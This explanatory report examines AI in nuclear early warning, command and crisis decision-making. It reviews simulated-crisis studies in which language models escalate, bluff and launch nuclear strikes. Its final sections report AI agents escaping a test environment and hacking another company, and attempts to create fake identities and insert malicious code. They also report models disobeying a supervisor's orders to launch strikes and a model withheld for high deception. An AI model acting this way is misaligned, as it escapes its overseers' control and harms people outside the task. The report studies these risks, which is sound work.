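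Russia and the United States can launch on warning, after their sensors indicate an attack but before the first warhead lands. France has no such policy, and China and India typically store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, according to SIPRI. The same software error would therefore be more dangerous in Russia or the United States than in India, although missiles between India and Pakistan would have a much shorter distance to fly.

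### Why most alarms would be false

Even a very accurate warning system can be wrong nearly every time it sounds an alarm, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack occurs on one day in a million, and that the system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. Over a million days, it would produce about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so about 1% of its alarms would be real.

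If AI cut false alarms tenfold without missing any more attacks, about 9% of alarms would be real. That would be a large improvement, but most alarms would still be false.

| Illustrative warning system | False alarms per million days | Average time between false alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original system | 100 | 27 years | 1% |
| AI cuts false alarms tenfold | 10 | 270 years | 9% |
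| Two original systems that must agree, with independent errors | 0.01 | 270,000 years | 99% |
| Two original systems that must agree, but the second repeats a tenth of the first's false alarms | 10 | 270 years | 9% |

Trust in the system may grow faster than its accuracy. Officers using the original system would probably see a false alarm in a long career, while those using the improved one would almost certainly never see one. Suppose leaders would launch in response to 1% of the original system's false alarms, and the chance of a mistaken launch is therefore one in a million per day. If they would launch in response to 20% of the improved system's false alarms, the chance doubles to two in a million. Because the improved system gives a tenth as many false alarms, it reduces the danger only if leaders become less than ten times as likely to launch in response to one.

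The table also shows why adding a second source of warning can help more than improving the first. If two independent systems must agree before an alarm is raised, the alarm is almost certainly real, though about 2% of attacks are missed instead of 1%. But most of the benefit disappears if the systems share even a few of their errors. Two AI systems trained on the same simulated attacks might well share errors, and software that merges satellite and radar data into a single assessment could hide a disagreement between the two sources.

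An AI warning system would be hard to train without simulated attacks, because no real nuclear attack has provided the data it would need. Missile tests and space launches give engineers real examples of single launches, but not of hundreds at once. Dumbacher calls the shortage of good training data a notable challenge, and considers the main danger of AI in nuclear forces to be false information entering the intelligence or command system.

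### Petrov and the training tape

On September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported American missiles on their way to the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false because the system showed only five missiles and he expected a real first strike to involve far more. It later emerged that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for launches. Accounts agree that Petrov did not report an attack, but they differ on what he did instead. According to some, he kept the alarm to himself, while according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article by Horowitz, he reported a malfunction.

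Petrov caught the error because he knew something that was not in the satellite data. If he had trusted the computer, his superiors would have received a warning of nuclear attack at a very tense point in the Cold War. War might still not have followed, because they would have had to believe the warning and order a launch, and Soviet radars would have found no missiles. One good judgement is also too little evidence to tell how often officers in his position would get it right.

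The satellites in 1983 did not use machine learning, so the incident is only indirect evidence about AI. A modern system could include Petrov's reasoning as a rule that five missiles are too few for a first strike. An enemy who learned of the rule might plan a small opening attack on the country's leaders, which could also fool a person who reasoned as Petrov did.

In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, and the screens showed a large Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken it for a real attack, because a good training tape imitates exactly what the sensors would report. That depends on where the AI gets its data. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. An AI with its own connection to the sensors might have found the same contradiction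 faster.

### Less time and false information

AI in conventional forces can also shorten the time for a nuclear decision. If it speeds up conventional war, a government may fear losing its leaders or command centres before it can decide. Horowitz warns that it may then adopt launch on warning or give lower-ranking officers advance authority to launch. In the nuclear crisis game described above, some teams that knew their command system was vulnerable did this.

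Decision-support systems could affect the same decision by changing what leaders expect. SIPRI distinguishes predictions based on physics, such as where a missile will land, from predictions about what a rival intends. Machines do the first well, but a rival's intentions can't be calculated the way a flight path can. If such a system persuaded leaders during a crisis that the chance of attack on a given day was one in 1,000 rather than one in a million, an alarm from the original warning system in the table would seem 91% likely to be real, even though the sensors had not changed. If the prediction was wrong, a false alarm that leaders would have dismissed a week earlier could look like confirmation.

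An enemy might cause such errors deliberately by feeding false signals to the sensors or corrupting the software's training data. Hackers could also delay a genuine warning or block a leader's orders. Maas and colleagues use the term "catalytic escalation" for a third party setting off a nuclear war between two states, for example with a cyberattack that each blames on the other. Fake videos or fake intercepted orders could have a similar effect without a breach of the command system.

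Nobody has shown publicly that an outsider could make a major power's warning network show a convincing attack that isn't happening. The outsider would have to cause false readings in several kinds of sensor at about the same time. Misleading leaders about a rival's intentions looks easier, since information about intentions already comes from sources of very uneven quality.

### Conventional attacks on nuclear systems

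Some equipment serves both nuclear and conventional forces, an overlap that specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire either kind. Lin imagines an AI with authority to attack satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also support nuclear forces, the enemy may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming. This could happen even if no AI were connected to nuclear command and the AI attacking the satellites worked as its owner intended.

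The war in Ukraine offers a partial test. According to SIPRI, Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia revised its nuclear doctrine in 2024 to explicitly include drones among the air attacks that might justify a nuclear response, but it has not used nuclear weapons, even after the attack on its bomber bases in June 2025. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* reports that India attacked infrastructure related to Pakistan's nuclear weapons in their 2025 conflict, which also stayed conventional.

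These cases are evidence against the idea that any attack on a nuclear-related target leads quickly to nuclear war. They are weaker evidence about an attack that threatens most of a country's ability to retaliate. Russia still had its submarines and land-based missiles after losing some bombers, so it did not have to respond immediately.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could weaken a rival's second-strike capability by combining data from satellites, drones and other sensors quickly enough to follow mobile missile launchers. At sea, it could look for faint signs of a submarine in recordings from sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The US Office of Naval Research has tried to train AI to outperform people at underwater tracking, according to Horowitz.

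After finding a mobile launcher, an attacker has to keep tracking it. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can move 10 kilometres in the 15 minutes a missile might take to arrive. The attacker has to track every launcher at the same time and pass each new position to a weapon in flight, and some of the targets may be decoys. Submarines are even harder to track because small underwater drones have little power, radio signals barely travel through seawater, and watching even the known passages would take a very large number of sensors. Better AI alone cannot remove these obstacles, though advances in batteries and communications might reduce them.

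The size of an arsenal strongly affects whether any of it would survive an attack. Suppose an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each launcher and the chances are independent. The chance of destroying every launcher is about 35% if a state has 10 and less than one in 30,000 if it has 100. This fits SIPRI's judgement that large and varied arsenals will probably stay secure in the near term, while smaller ones such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable. Large arsenals would be in more danger than this example suggests if one breakthrough exposed every launcher at once, because the chances would no longer be independent.

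Fear of a military technology can affect nuclear policy before the technology works. SIPRI thinks one reason China is building more nuclear weapons is probably its worry about American conventional weapons, which it expects to become more autonomous. A larger arsenal may make China more secure and a first strike less attractive, but it may also lead the United States and India to build more weapons of their own.

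### Perimeter and automated retaliation

Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union developed a partly automatic retaliation system known as Perimeter or Dead Hand. In most accounts, leaders had to switch it on during a crisis. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to check for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it transferred launch authority to officers in a protected bunker, who could fire rockets that would broadcast the launch order to the surviving forces.

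Accounts differ on how much of this was automatic and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. The system may still exist in some form. Perimeter shows that automation can appeal to a government afraid of losing its leaders in a first strike, but not that any government has handed the final decision to a machine. In most accounts, officers in the bunker would still make that decision. The lack of an accidental launch does not show that the design was safe, because nobody outside Russia knows how often the system was switched on or how close it came to a mistake.

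Perimeter may even have made the Soviet Union less likely to launch on a false alarm. Leaders who believed that retaliation would follow their deaths could afford to wait for the first explosion. In War on the Rocks, Lowther and McGiffin made a similar case for an American dead hand, which Lin's remark about serious proposals overlooks or dismisses:

1. Hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles leave the United States less time to respond.
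2. An enemy might therefore hope to destroy the command system before a president can order retaliation.
3. An automated system would retaliate anyway.
4. The enemy would gain nothing by striking first, so it would not strike.

The argument depends on the system never retaliating by mistake. Waiting for both actual explosions and lost communications is much safer than reacting to a satellite warning, but the two signals could share a cause. A single nuclear accident could set off the sensors and cut communications, and a hacker might imitate both signals. The third step also adds little for a country that keeps submarines at sea, unless the enemy could block every way of sending them orders. Submarine forces like Britain's, better communications and a clear line of succession can provide much of the same assurance without an automatic system.

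### An experiment on automated threats

A government might also automate its nuclear weapons to win a confrontation. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small territory is hard to believe, because carrying it out would probably destroy the country that made it. Fear of destruction would not stop a computer from launching, so a leader could make the threat more believable by handing over the decision, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window.

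*Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2026; preprint April 2025) tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030, and President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if it sends missiles or strike aircraft against his troops. Some participants read that the launch would be automatic and others that it would not. In both versions, British and American intelligence confirms that Putin has given the order.

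| Participants | Did automation make nuclear use seem likelier? | Did it make people less willing to defy the threat? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes. 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 10.9% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | In that direction, but not statistically significant |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No. About 39% in both versions | Yes. Support for defying it fell by about 9 points |

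Schwartz and Horowitz told participants in the first study that either Putin or a computer would make the final decision. They removed that wording from the later studies because it might have exaggerated the difference. The politicians, unlike the public, read both versions, in random order. This gave the small sample more statistical power but may have drawn attention to the contrast between the versions.

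The results are stronger evidence for a temptation to automate than for the proposed explanation, that automation makes a threat believable. If that explanation were right, the politicians should have thought nuclear use more likely, and they did not. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have felt that an automated threat would give them a better excuse for backing down. Both suggestions are plausible, but the experiment did not test either.

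Participants in the scenario knew that the system was switched on. Real leaders would not know this for certain, because a government could claim to have automated its weapons while keeping a person in charge. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret, which suited the system's purpose of guaranteeing retaliation but would have made it useless for intimidating NATO.

Automating a nuclear threat can make it a better deterrent and still make nuclear war more likely. In an invented example, Putin tries to take Estonia, and automation reduces the chance that NATO intervenes from 45% to 36%. Once NATO intervenes, the chance of nuclear use is 10% if Putin keeps control and 90% if the automated system works as announced. The overall chance of nuclear use therefore rises from 4.5% to about 32%. A leader could improve the odds of getting Estonia while making the outcome far worse for everyone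 if the gamble fails.

### How AI could make nuclear war less likely

The same false alarms are also an argument for using AI in nuclear forces. Software that recognises sunlight on clouds, a research rocket or a faulty sensor could stop a false alarm before it reaches a president. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) argues that AI in early-warning systems could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better. The base-rate example supports this as long as officers still treat an alarm as probably false.

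AI could also give leaders more time. Suppose warning crews need six minutes to assess an attack and software cuts this to three. A president who had three minutes to decide would then have six, enough to ask for another check. But the president gains this time only if crews trust the software enough not to repeat its work, and crews who trust it that much may also accept its mistakes. Horowitz warns that crews who trust it too little might take a false alarm for a real attack, even when the software had correctly identified it as false.

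Safer communications would help in a different way, because a president who is confident that an order will get through after an attack has less reason to give one before it. American officers who spoke at a 2025 conference wanted AI to move information through nuclear command faster and more securely, with people in or at least on the loop, according to TWZ's *This Is How the Military Wants AI to Help Control America's Nuclear*. AI could also search a country's own command network for weaknesses before an enemy finds them.

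Some uncrewed weapons could also make retaliation surer and an early launch less necessary. A country with only a few submarines might keep nuclear-armed drones at sea for months, so that an enemy could not destroy its whole sea-based force in port. The drawback is weaker control over a nuclear weapon with nobody on board, especially if communications fail. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, though its progress is uncertain. The United States decided against flying nuclear missions with an uncrewed version of its B-21 bomber.

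Armed forces have strong reasons to be careful with AI, because they want their weapons to work and leaders rarely want to give up control over whether to fight a nuclear war. According to Dumbacher, most of the current American modernisation replaces analogue equipment with digital and does not necessarily add machine learning. Horowitz argues that governments confident in their ability to retaliate are the least likely to take dangerous risks with AI. This is more reassuring about the United States than about North Korea or Pakistan, which may feel a greater need for automation and have less money to test it.

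### Lin's way of weighing costs and benefits

Because the same technology can reduce one risk and raise another, Lin proposes judging each use separately. A use is less risky if mistakes do little harm, companies already do something similar, and people have time to review the results. It is also less risky if there is a clear way to tell whether the AI was right, the rest of the system works without the AI, and safeguards can prevent the worst consequences of a failure. The case for a use is stronger when it meets more of these conditions.

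| Lin's condition | Predicting when missile parts will fail | Planning a cruise missile's route before a war | Deciding whether an attack is under way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes do little harm | Usually | Not if the plan is used | No |
| Companies do something similar | Yes | Partly | Only for parts of the task |
| People have time to review it | Yes | Yes | A few minutes at most |
| There is a clear right answer | Yes | Partly | Yes, but perhaps too late |
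| The system works without it | Yes | Yes | Depends on the design |
| Something can prevent the worst result | Yes | Yes, before launch | Only if people and other sensors can overrule it |

The ratings in the table apply Lin's conditions to examples from his article. Maintenance rates well above attack assessment. Counting the conditions each use meets would be a mistake, because a use could meet five and still fail the most important one. Lin accepts that the conditions measure different things and offers no common scale.

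Lin also wants governments to consider AI together with the weapons it supports. For example, getting rid of silo-based missiles would make a false alarm less dangerous because there would be no silo missiles to launch before an attack destroyed them, though he does not say whether the United States should do so. AI could also improve control over the weapons by flagging signs that someone with access to them has become unreliable, or by recognising people from the way they walk.

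The conditions work less well for AI that threatens another country's weapons. Submarine-tracking software could meet nearly all of them. Its owner would have weeks to review the results, could check them against real submarines, and could switch the software off without harming anything else. Yet a rival that believed its submarines were no longer safe might put its remaining missiles on higher alert. Lin thinks states are very unlikely to agree on limits to such systems, because an inspector cannot tell what a computer is for without seeing the code running on it. The rival would then have to protect itself, perhaps with quieter submarines or more missiles ready to launch on warning.

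## How language models behave in simulated crises

Officials in a nuclear crisis could soon be reading assessments and options written by a language model. Because several nuclear powers have pledged to leave the launch decision to people, a model would influence events mainly through its advice. There is no public evidence yet of how models would advise officials in a real crisis, so researchers put them in simulated crises and record what they choose.

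### The first experiments

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0. In each simulation, a single model ran eight imaginary countries for 14 days. Every day the countries picked from 27 actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack, and a language model described the consequences. All five models escalated, often unpredictably. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

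GPT-4-Base escalated more than the other models. Elbaum and Panter (2025) point out in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that it was also the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce more of those they prefer. This suggests that ordinary safety training makes models more restrained, although a single model without that training is weak evidence.

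Lamparth and colleagues (2024) put national-security experts and language models through the same simulated US–China crisis, which offered no nuclear options. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when details of the scenario changed.

### Payne's nuclear tournament

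In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two rival nuclear powers modelled loosely on the Cold War United States and Soviet Union. One side had better technology and 1,944 nuclear warheads, while the other had 347 warheads and a much larger army. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

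On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender through protests, sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The models saw descriptions of these actions but not their numerical scores. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright.

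| Model | Games at or above tactical nuclear use | Games at or above a threat to destroy cities | Games with full nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% (one game, by choice) | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% (two games, both by accident) | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

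A game between two copies of the same model counts twice in the percentages, and the win figures exclude such games. Tactical use here means smaller nuclear strikes, mainly on military targets.

The separate signals let Payne measure bluffing. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time. At higher levels, its actions went further than its signals in 60% to 70% of cases. Gemini's actions matched its signals only half the time overall, which made it hard to predict but did not help it win.

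The models never made a concession in about 650 decisions, although eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, ranging from symbolic gestures to surrender. The mildest action they chose was returning their forces to their starting positions, which they did 6.9% of the time. Payne could follow up 28 turns in which a model launched a nuclear strike or threatened to destroy cities, and the opponent de-escalated after only 4 of them.

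GPT-5.2's behaviour changed the most when a game had a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it reached that level every time and won three-quarters of its games. In one game, Payne's scenario included a warning that defeat would destroy GPT-5.2's government. The model held back for 18 turns and then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

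The games with deadlines also had more alarming scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of time pressure and the stakes. But a threat to survival cannot be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also reached the nuclear level in a race for mineral rights, where the loser faced economic and technological decline rather than destruction.

GPT-5.2's "strictly limited" strikes became a full nuclear attack because of a rule that simulated accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, even announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. In the other game in which GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war, it had chosen a final warning, and the same rule escalated that to full nuclear war. Gemini was the only model to choose full nuclear war deliberately, in a scenario where it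 was told that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant total annihilation.

### What the 95% figure measures

The most widely reported result of Payne's study is a figure of 95%, which people have applied to several different outcomes. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to signalling in the headline, but quotes Payne applying it to tactical nuclear use. The paper reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games, and that at least one side reached the level of tactical use in 95%.

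The Tom's Hardware article *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* gives the second result as 20 of 21 games. The exception must be the game GPT-5.2 played against itself, because neither copy went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration.

Even the most aggressive model chose actions at or above the tactical level in at most 11% of its decisions, according to *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the web forum LessWrong. The 95% figure therefore does not mean that a model asked what to do will recommend a nuclear strike 95% of the time. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) comes close to that reading when it reports that models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time".

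The two percentages are compatible because each game contains many decisions. An average game lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 32 choices. If each choice independently had a 10% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 97% of games would include at least one strike (1 − 0.9³²).

Even as a share of games, 95% may overstate how often the models meant to use nuclear weapons. Payne's category of tactical use includes every action from a limited nuclear strike upwards, and two of these only threaten an attack on cities. A model that jumped from conventional war to such a threat would therefore count as having used a nuclear weapon. The results also include accidents, 46 by the LessWrong critique's count. An accident could turn a threat to use nuclear weapons into an actual strike, but could never make an action milder. Payne has published the full results, so someone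 could recount the games using only the strikes that a model chose.

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Jensen and colleagues' benchmark uses many short questions instead of long games. The research institute CSIS and the company Scale AI produced it, and Scale AI presented it in *Introducing NDM Bench* on December 3, 2026. International-relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 concern escalation and the rest arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons and efforts to stop it. Changing the countries and adding sentences turned these into 9,514 prompts. Eight American and Chinese models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

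In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up 8% of answers from Baidu's ERNIE, the lowest share of any model, and 23% from Zhipu's GLM, the highest. Almost all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers, and Claude never recommended it.

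How often a model recommended escalation did not predict its answers on other subjects. Gemini recommended no escalation in 58% of answers, the highest share of any model, but declined to cooperate on arms control 69% of the time. Claude was also among the least forceful models in a crisis, yet it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Every model nearly always answered no when asked whether a country should build nuclear weapons.

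All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts. This is a strict test of consistency, since even a model that gave its most common answer to every prompt 85% of the time would give it in all five runs on only about 44% of prompts (0.85⁵). It is more worrying that on 24% of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked once and was advised to make a nuclear threat would not know that asking again might produce advice to send a diplomatic note.

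Which country was making the decision also made a large difference. Averaged over all the models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and good advice might reflect them. Some of the answers for China, for example, cited its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Telling the models that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response had less effect. The largest increase was 8 percentage points, for DeepSeek.

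### Instructions that calm a model or provoke it

Elbaum and Panter tested whether wording could also make a model less aggressive. They reran a version of Rivera's simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They chose it as a hard test because they expected it to escalate readily. Each country received an escalation score based on its actions, and the average score was 6.37 under the original settings.

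| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.37 | – |
| Ask for a private plan that balances goals and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Make the model's output much less random | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask for private thoughts about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Asking for thoughts about de-escalation also eliminated nuclear attacks, which had occurred about six times across ten simulations. A short summary of research on how escalation works reduced the average score by only 8%. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because an ordinary user can make these changes at no cost.

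The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Elbaum and Panter tested one small model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals. A country that gave in to every demand could have earned an excellent score, but such advice would be useless to a government trying to deter an invasion. Instructions may also fail when the stakes are highest. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises experiments on 12 later models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. Models with stronger reasoning were no safer.

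An instruction can also make a model more likely to recommend a nuclear strike, even when its author doesn't intend that. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country on the last move of a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs with an English prompt and in none with a Japanese one. The rate rose to 93% when the English prompt also told the model to write out all its analysis in English, and was 37% when it told the model to reason in Japanese instead.

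Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language, so using Japanese does not reliably prevent launches. The rise in the launch rate from 40% to 93% when the model was asked to show its full analysis matters more for a military user, because that request looks like good practice. An organisation that tested its model without the request would badly underestimate how often the model recommends a launch when the request is included.

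### From a simulation to a real crisis

An argument from these experiments to a higher risk of war needs four steps:

1. Language models escalate in simulated crises.
2. They would give similar advice in real ones.
3. That advice would be more aggressive than what leaders would otherwise hear or decide.
4. Leaders would follow it often enough to change what happens.

The experiments support the first step, but how far a model escalates depends heavily on how the experiment is designed. Three of them tested GPT-5.2. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to Jensen's escalation questions. In Payne's games it reached the level of tactical nuclear use 64% of the time, and in Touchent's experiment it recommended a launch in at least 93% of runs under every condition. These figures measure different things, but they make it hard to say that GPT-5.2 has a single tendency it would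 show in a real crisis.

Both games rewarded aggression. In Payne's game, a country gained territory by escalating further than its opponent and could win outright with a full nuclear attack. One side's gain was always the other's loss, so the rules partly explain why the models refused to concede. In Touchent's game, a launch guaranteed victory. Touchent told the model that its leaders expected it to win, and did not mention civilians in the prompt. Touchent used the board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, so some of the models that launched in the game might have declined to advise on a real launch.

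A fixed list of actions can also exclude the advice a model would otherwise give. Jensen and colleagues reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added, and the models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Most of the alternatives they proposed were close to a listed option, often with conditions attached, which suggests that the list distorted the escalation results only modestly. The distortion was larger for arms control, where 14 of 24 answers rejected the choice between cooperating and refusing and proposed conditional cooperation instead.

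*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game with free-form moves and, at first, no assigned goals. Two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute avoided war, and did so again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson suggest that a game's objectives, rather than the models' own dispositions, may cause escalation, but they ran each version only a few times and say they cannot rule out other explanations.

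Governments give their staffs objectives, and "settle the dispute on our terms" is a realistic one. If a goal this ordinary is enough to make language models use nuclear weapons in a simulation, simulations that give the models no goal may understate the risk.

Panda and Reddie (2026) offer a different explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue that models learn to escalate from public writing on nuclear strategy, which discusses threats and resolve far more than accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely appear in the training data. This explanation would make the problem harder to avoid, because a model that learned to escalate this way would also tend to do so in a real crisis, whatever the rules of the test.

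Panda and Reddie also object that games between models reveal nothing about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. This is a good reason not to use models as stand-ins for Russian or Chinese leaders, but it is not an objection to using such games to study the models themselves.

The evidence is weakest on whether models are more aggressive than people. Payne and Jensen had no human participants, and Lamparth's comparison involved older models and no nuclear options. The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is not a fair baseline because games give human players a strong bias towards action, as League and Dawson note. A fair comparison would put people and models through the same scenario.

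Even an aggressive model might have little effect as an adviser. Suppose a leader acting alone would make a nuclear threat in 5% of serious crises, and a model recommends one in 20%. If the leader adopts the model's recommendation 10% of the time and otherwise decides alone, the chance of a threat rises to 6.5% (0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20%). If the leader alone would make a threat in 30% of crises, the same model would lower the chance to 29%. The effect grows with the leader's automation bias, and nobody has measured how strong that bias would be in a nuclear crisis.

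A model could also do harm without recommending force. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that current systems could overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their blind spots. A summary that left out the enemy's latest peace offer might do more damage than a reckless recommendation, which a leader can recognise and reject. None of the simulations measures this kind of harm.

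### Newer models and better tests

Researchers have published very little about how models released since mid-2026 behave in simulated crises. Claude Sonnet 4, which Payne tested, dates from May 2025, and by November 2026 Anthropic's models had reached version 5.5. The blogger Fitoussi (2026) included three of the 5.5 models in an informal test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*.

In one of Fitoussi's scenarios, an enemy missile battery is about to kill 1,000 civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attacked in none of 32 runs when the civilians on the other side were American, in 21 when they came from a fictional country and in 27 when they were Chinese. The pattern was weaker in Haiku 5.5, a related model, and did not appear in Opus 5.5. The scenario does not involve a nuclear strike, and a blog post with 32 runs per country is limited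 evidence. But the results suggest that a test with invented countries could miss large differences in how a new model treats real ones, and that a result for one version may not hold for another released under the same name.

Several improvements would be fairly easy. Researchers could give experts and models the same questions, as Jensen and colleagues recommend. They could change one feature of a game at a time, such as the deadline, the objective or the list of actions, and let accidents lower the level of force as well as raise it. They could also design games in which both sides do better by settling. If a model still refused every concession, researchers could attribute that to the model rather than to the scoring.

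Detecting rare failures requires far more runs than these studies used. If a model never recommends nuclear use in 300 runs of a prompt, the true rate of such recommendations could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, and the result would apply only to that prompt and that version of the model.

Matlin (2026), in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that open-ended wargames can expose failures but cannot show that a model is safe. The problem is worse when a language model also decides what happens after each move, as in Rivera's simulation, because its descriptions of events can escalate the crisis. Matlin wants any such wargame to have an auditable safety case before it informs plans, policy or decisions in a crisis.

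The most useful experiment would test how officials respond to a model's advice. Researchers could randomly assign teams of experienced officers and diplomats to handle the same simulated crisis with or without a model, using the documents, instructions and software that a real staff would have. Some of the assisted teams could receive a model deliberately made too aggressive. Comparing the teams' final decisions would show how much a model's aggression influences the people in charge.

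## Whether military use makes loss of control or seizure of power likelier

In a loss of control, an AI system no longer does what officials ask of it, and they cannot simply disregard what it does. A language model that recommends a nuclear threat does not fit this description, because it is doing what officials asked and they can ignore its advice. In a seizure of power, the systems do as they are told, but the person giving the orders uses them to overthrow a government or kill opponents. A safeguard against one of these dangers can be useless against the other, or even make it worse, though people often discuss the two together.

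### The loss-of-control argument

1. Some advanced AI systems may pursue aims their operators did not intend.
2. Military use gives these systems access to weapons, cyber tools and secret networks.
3. Secrecy keeps outside researchers from testing them.
4. In wartime, commanders want new systems before testers have finished.
5. Military use therefore makes it likelier that a system with unintended aims enters service and does great harm there.

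Without the first premise, the others would lead only to ordinary accidents. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defends a cautious version of it in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 26, 2026; described in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). He rejects the claim that advanced AI will inevitably seek power, but thinks AI systems will behave in unexpected ways and that some of this behaviour could be persistent, focused and destructive. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, finds this far too mild, arguing that a capable system would tend to acquire power because power helps with almost any goal.

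### Models that exceeded their tasks

Tests in 2026 provided the best evidence so far for the first premise. Seetharaman reported for Reuters that OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during cyber tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). These actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Most came from Anthropic's Mythos 5, and two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

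On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back.

None of this shows that a model was seeking power for its own sake. An agent that breaks into another company's systems during a test may only be trying to finish the test. But an agent doesn't need to seek power to be dangerous in military use. If a commander leaves an enemy radar alone because it is also part of a nuclear warning system, an agent that exceeds its orders to complete the mission could attack the radar and start the escalation the commander was trying to avoid.

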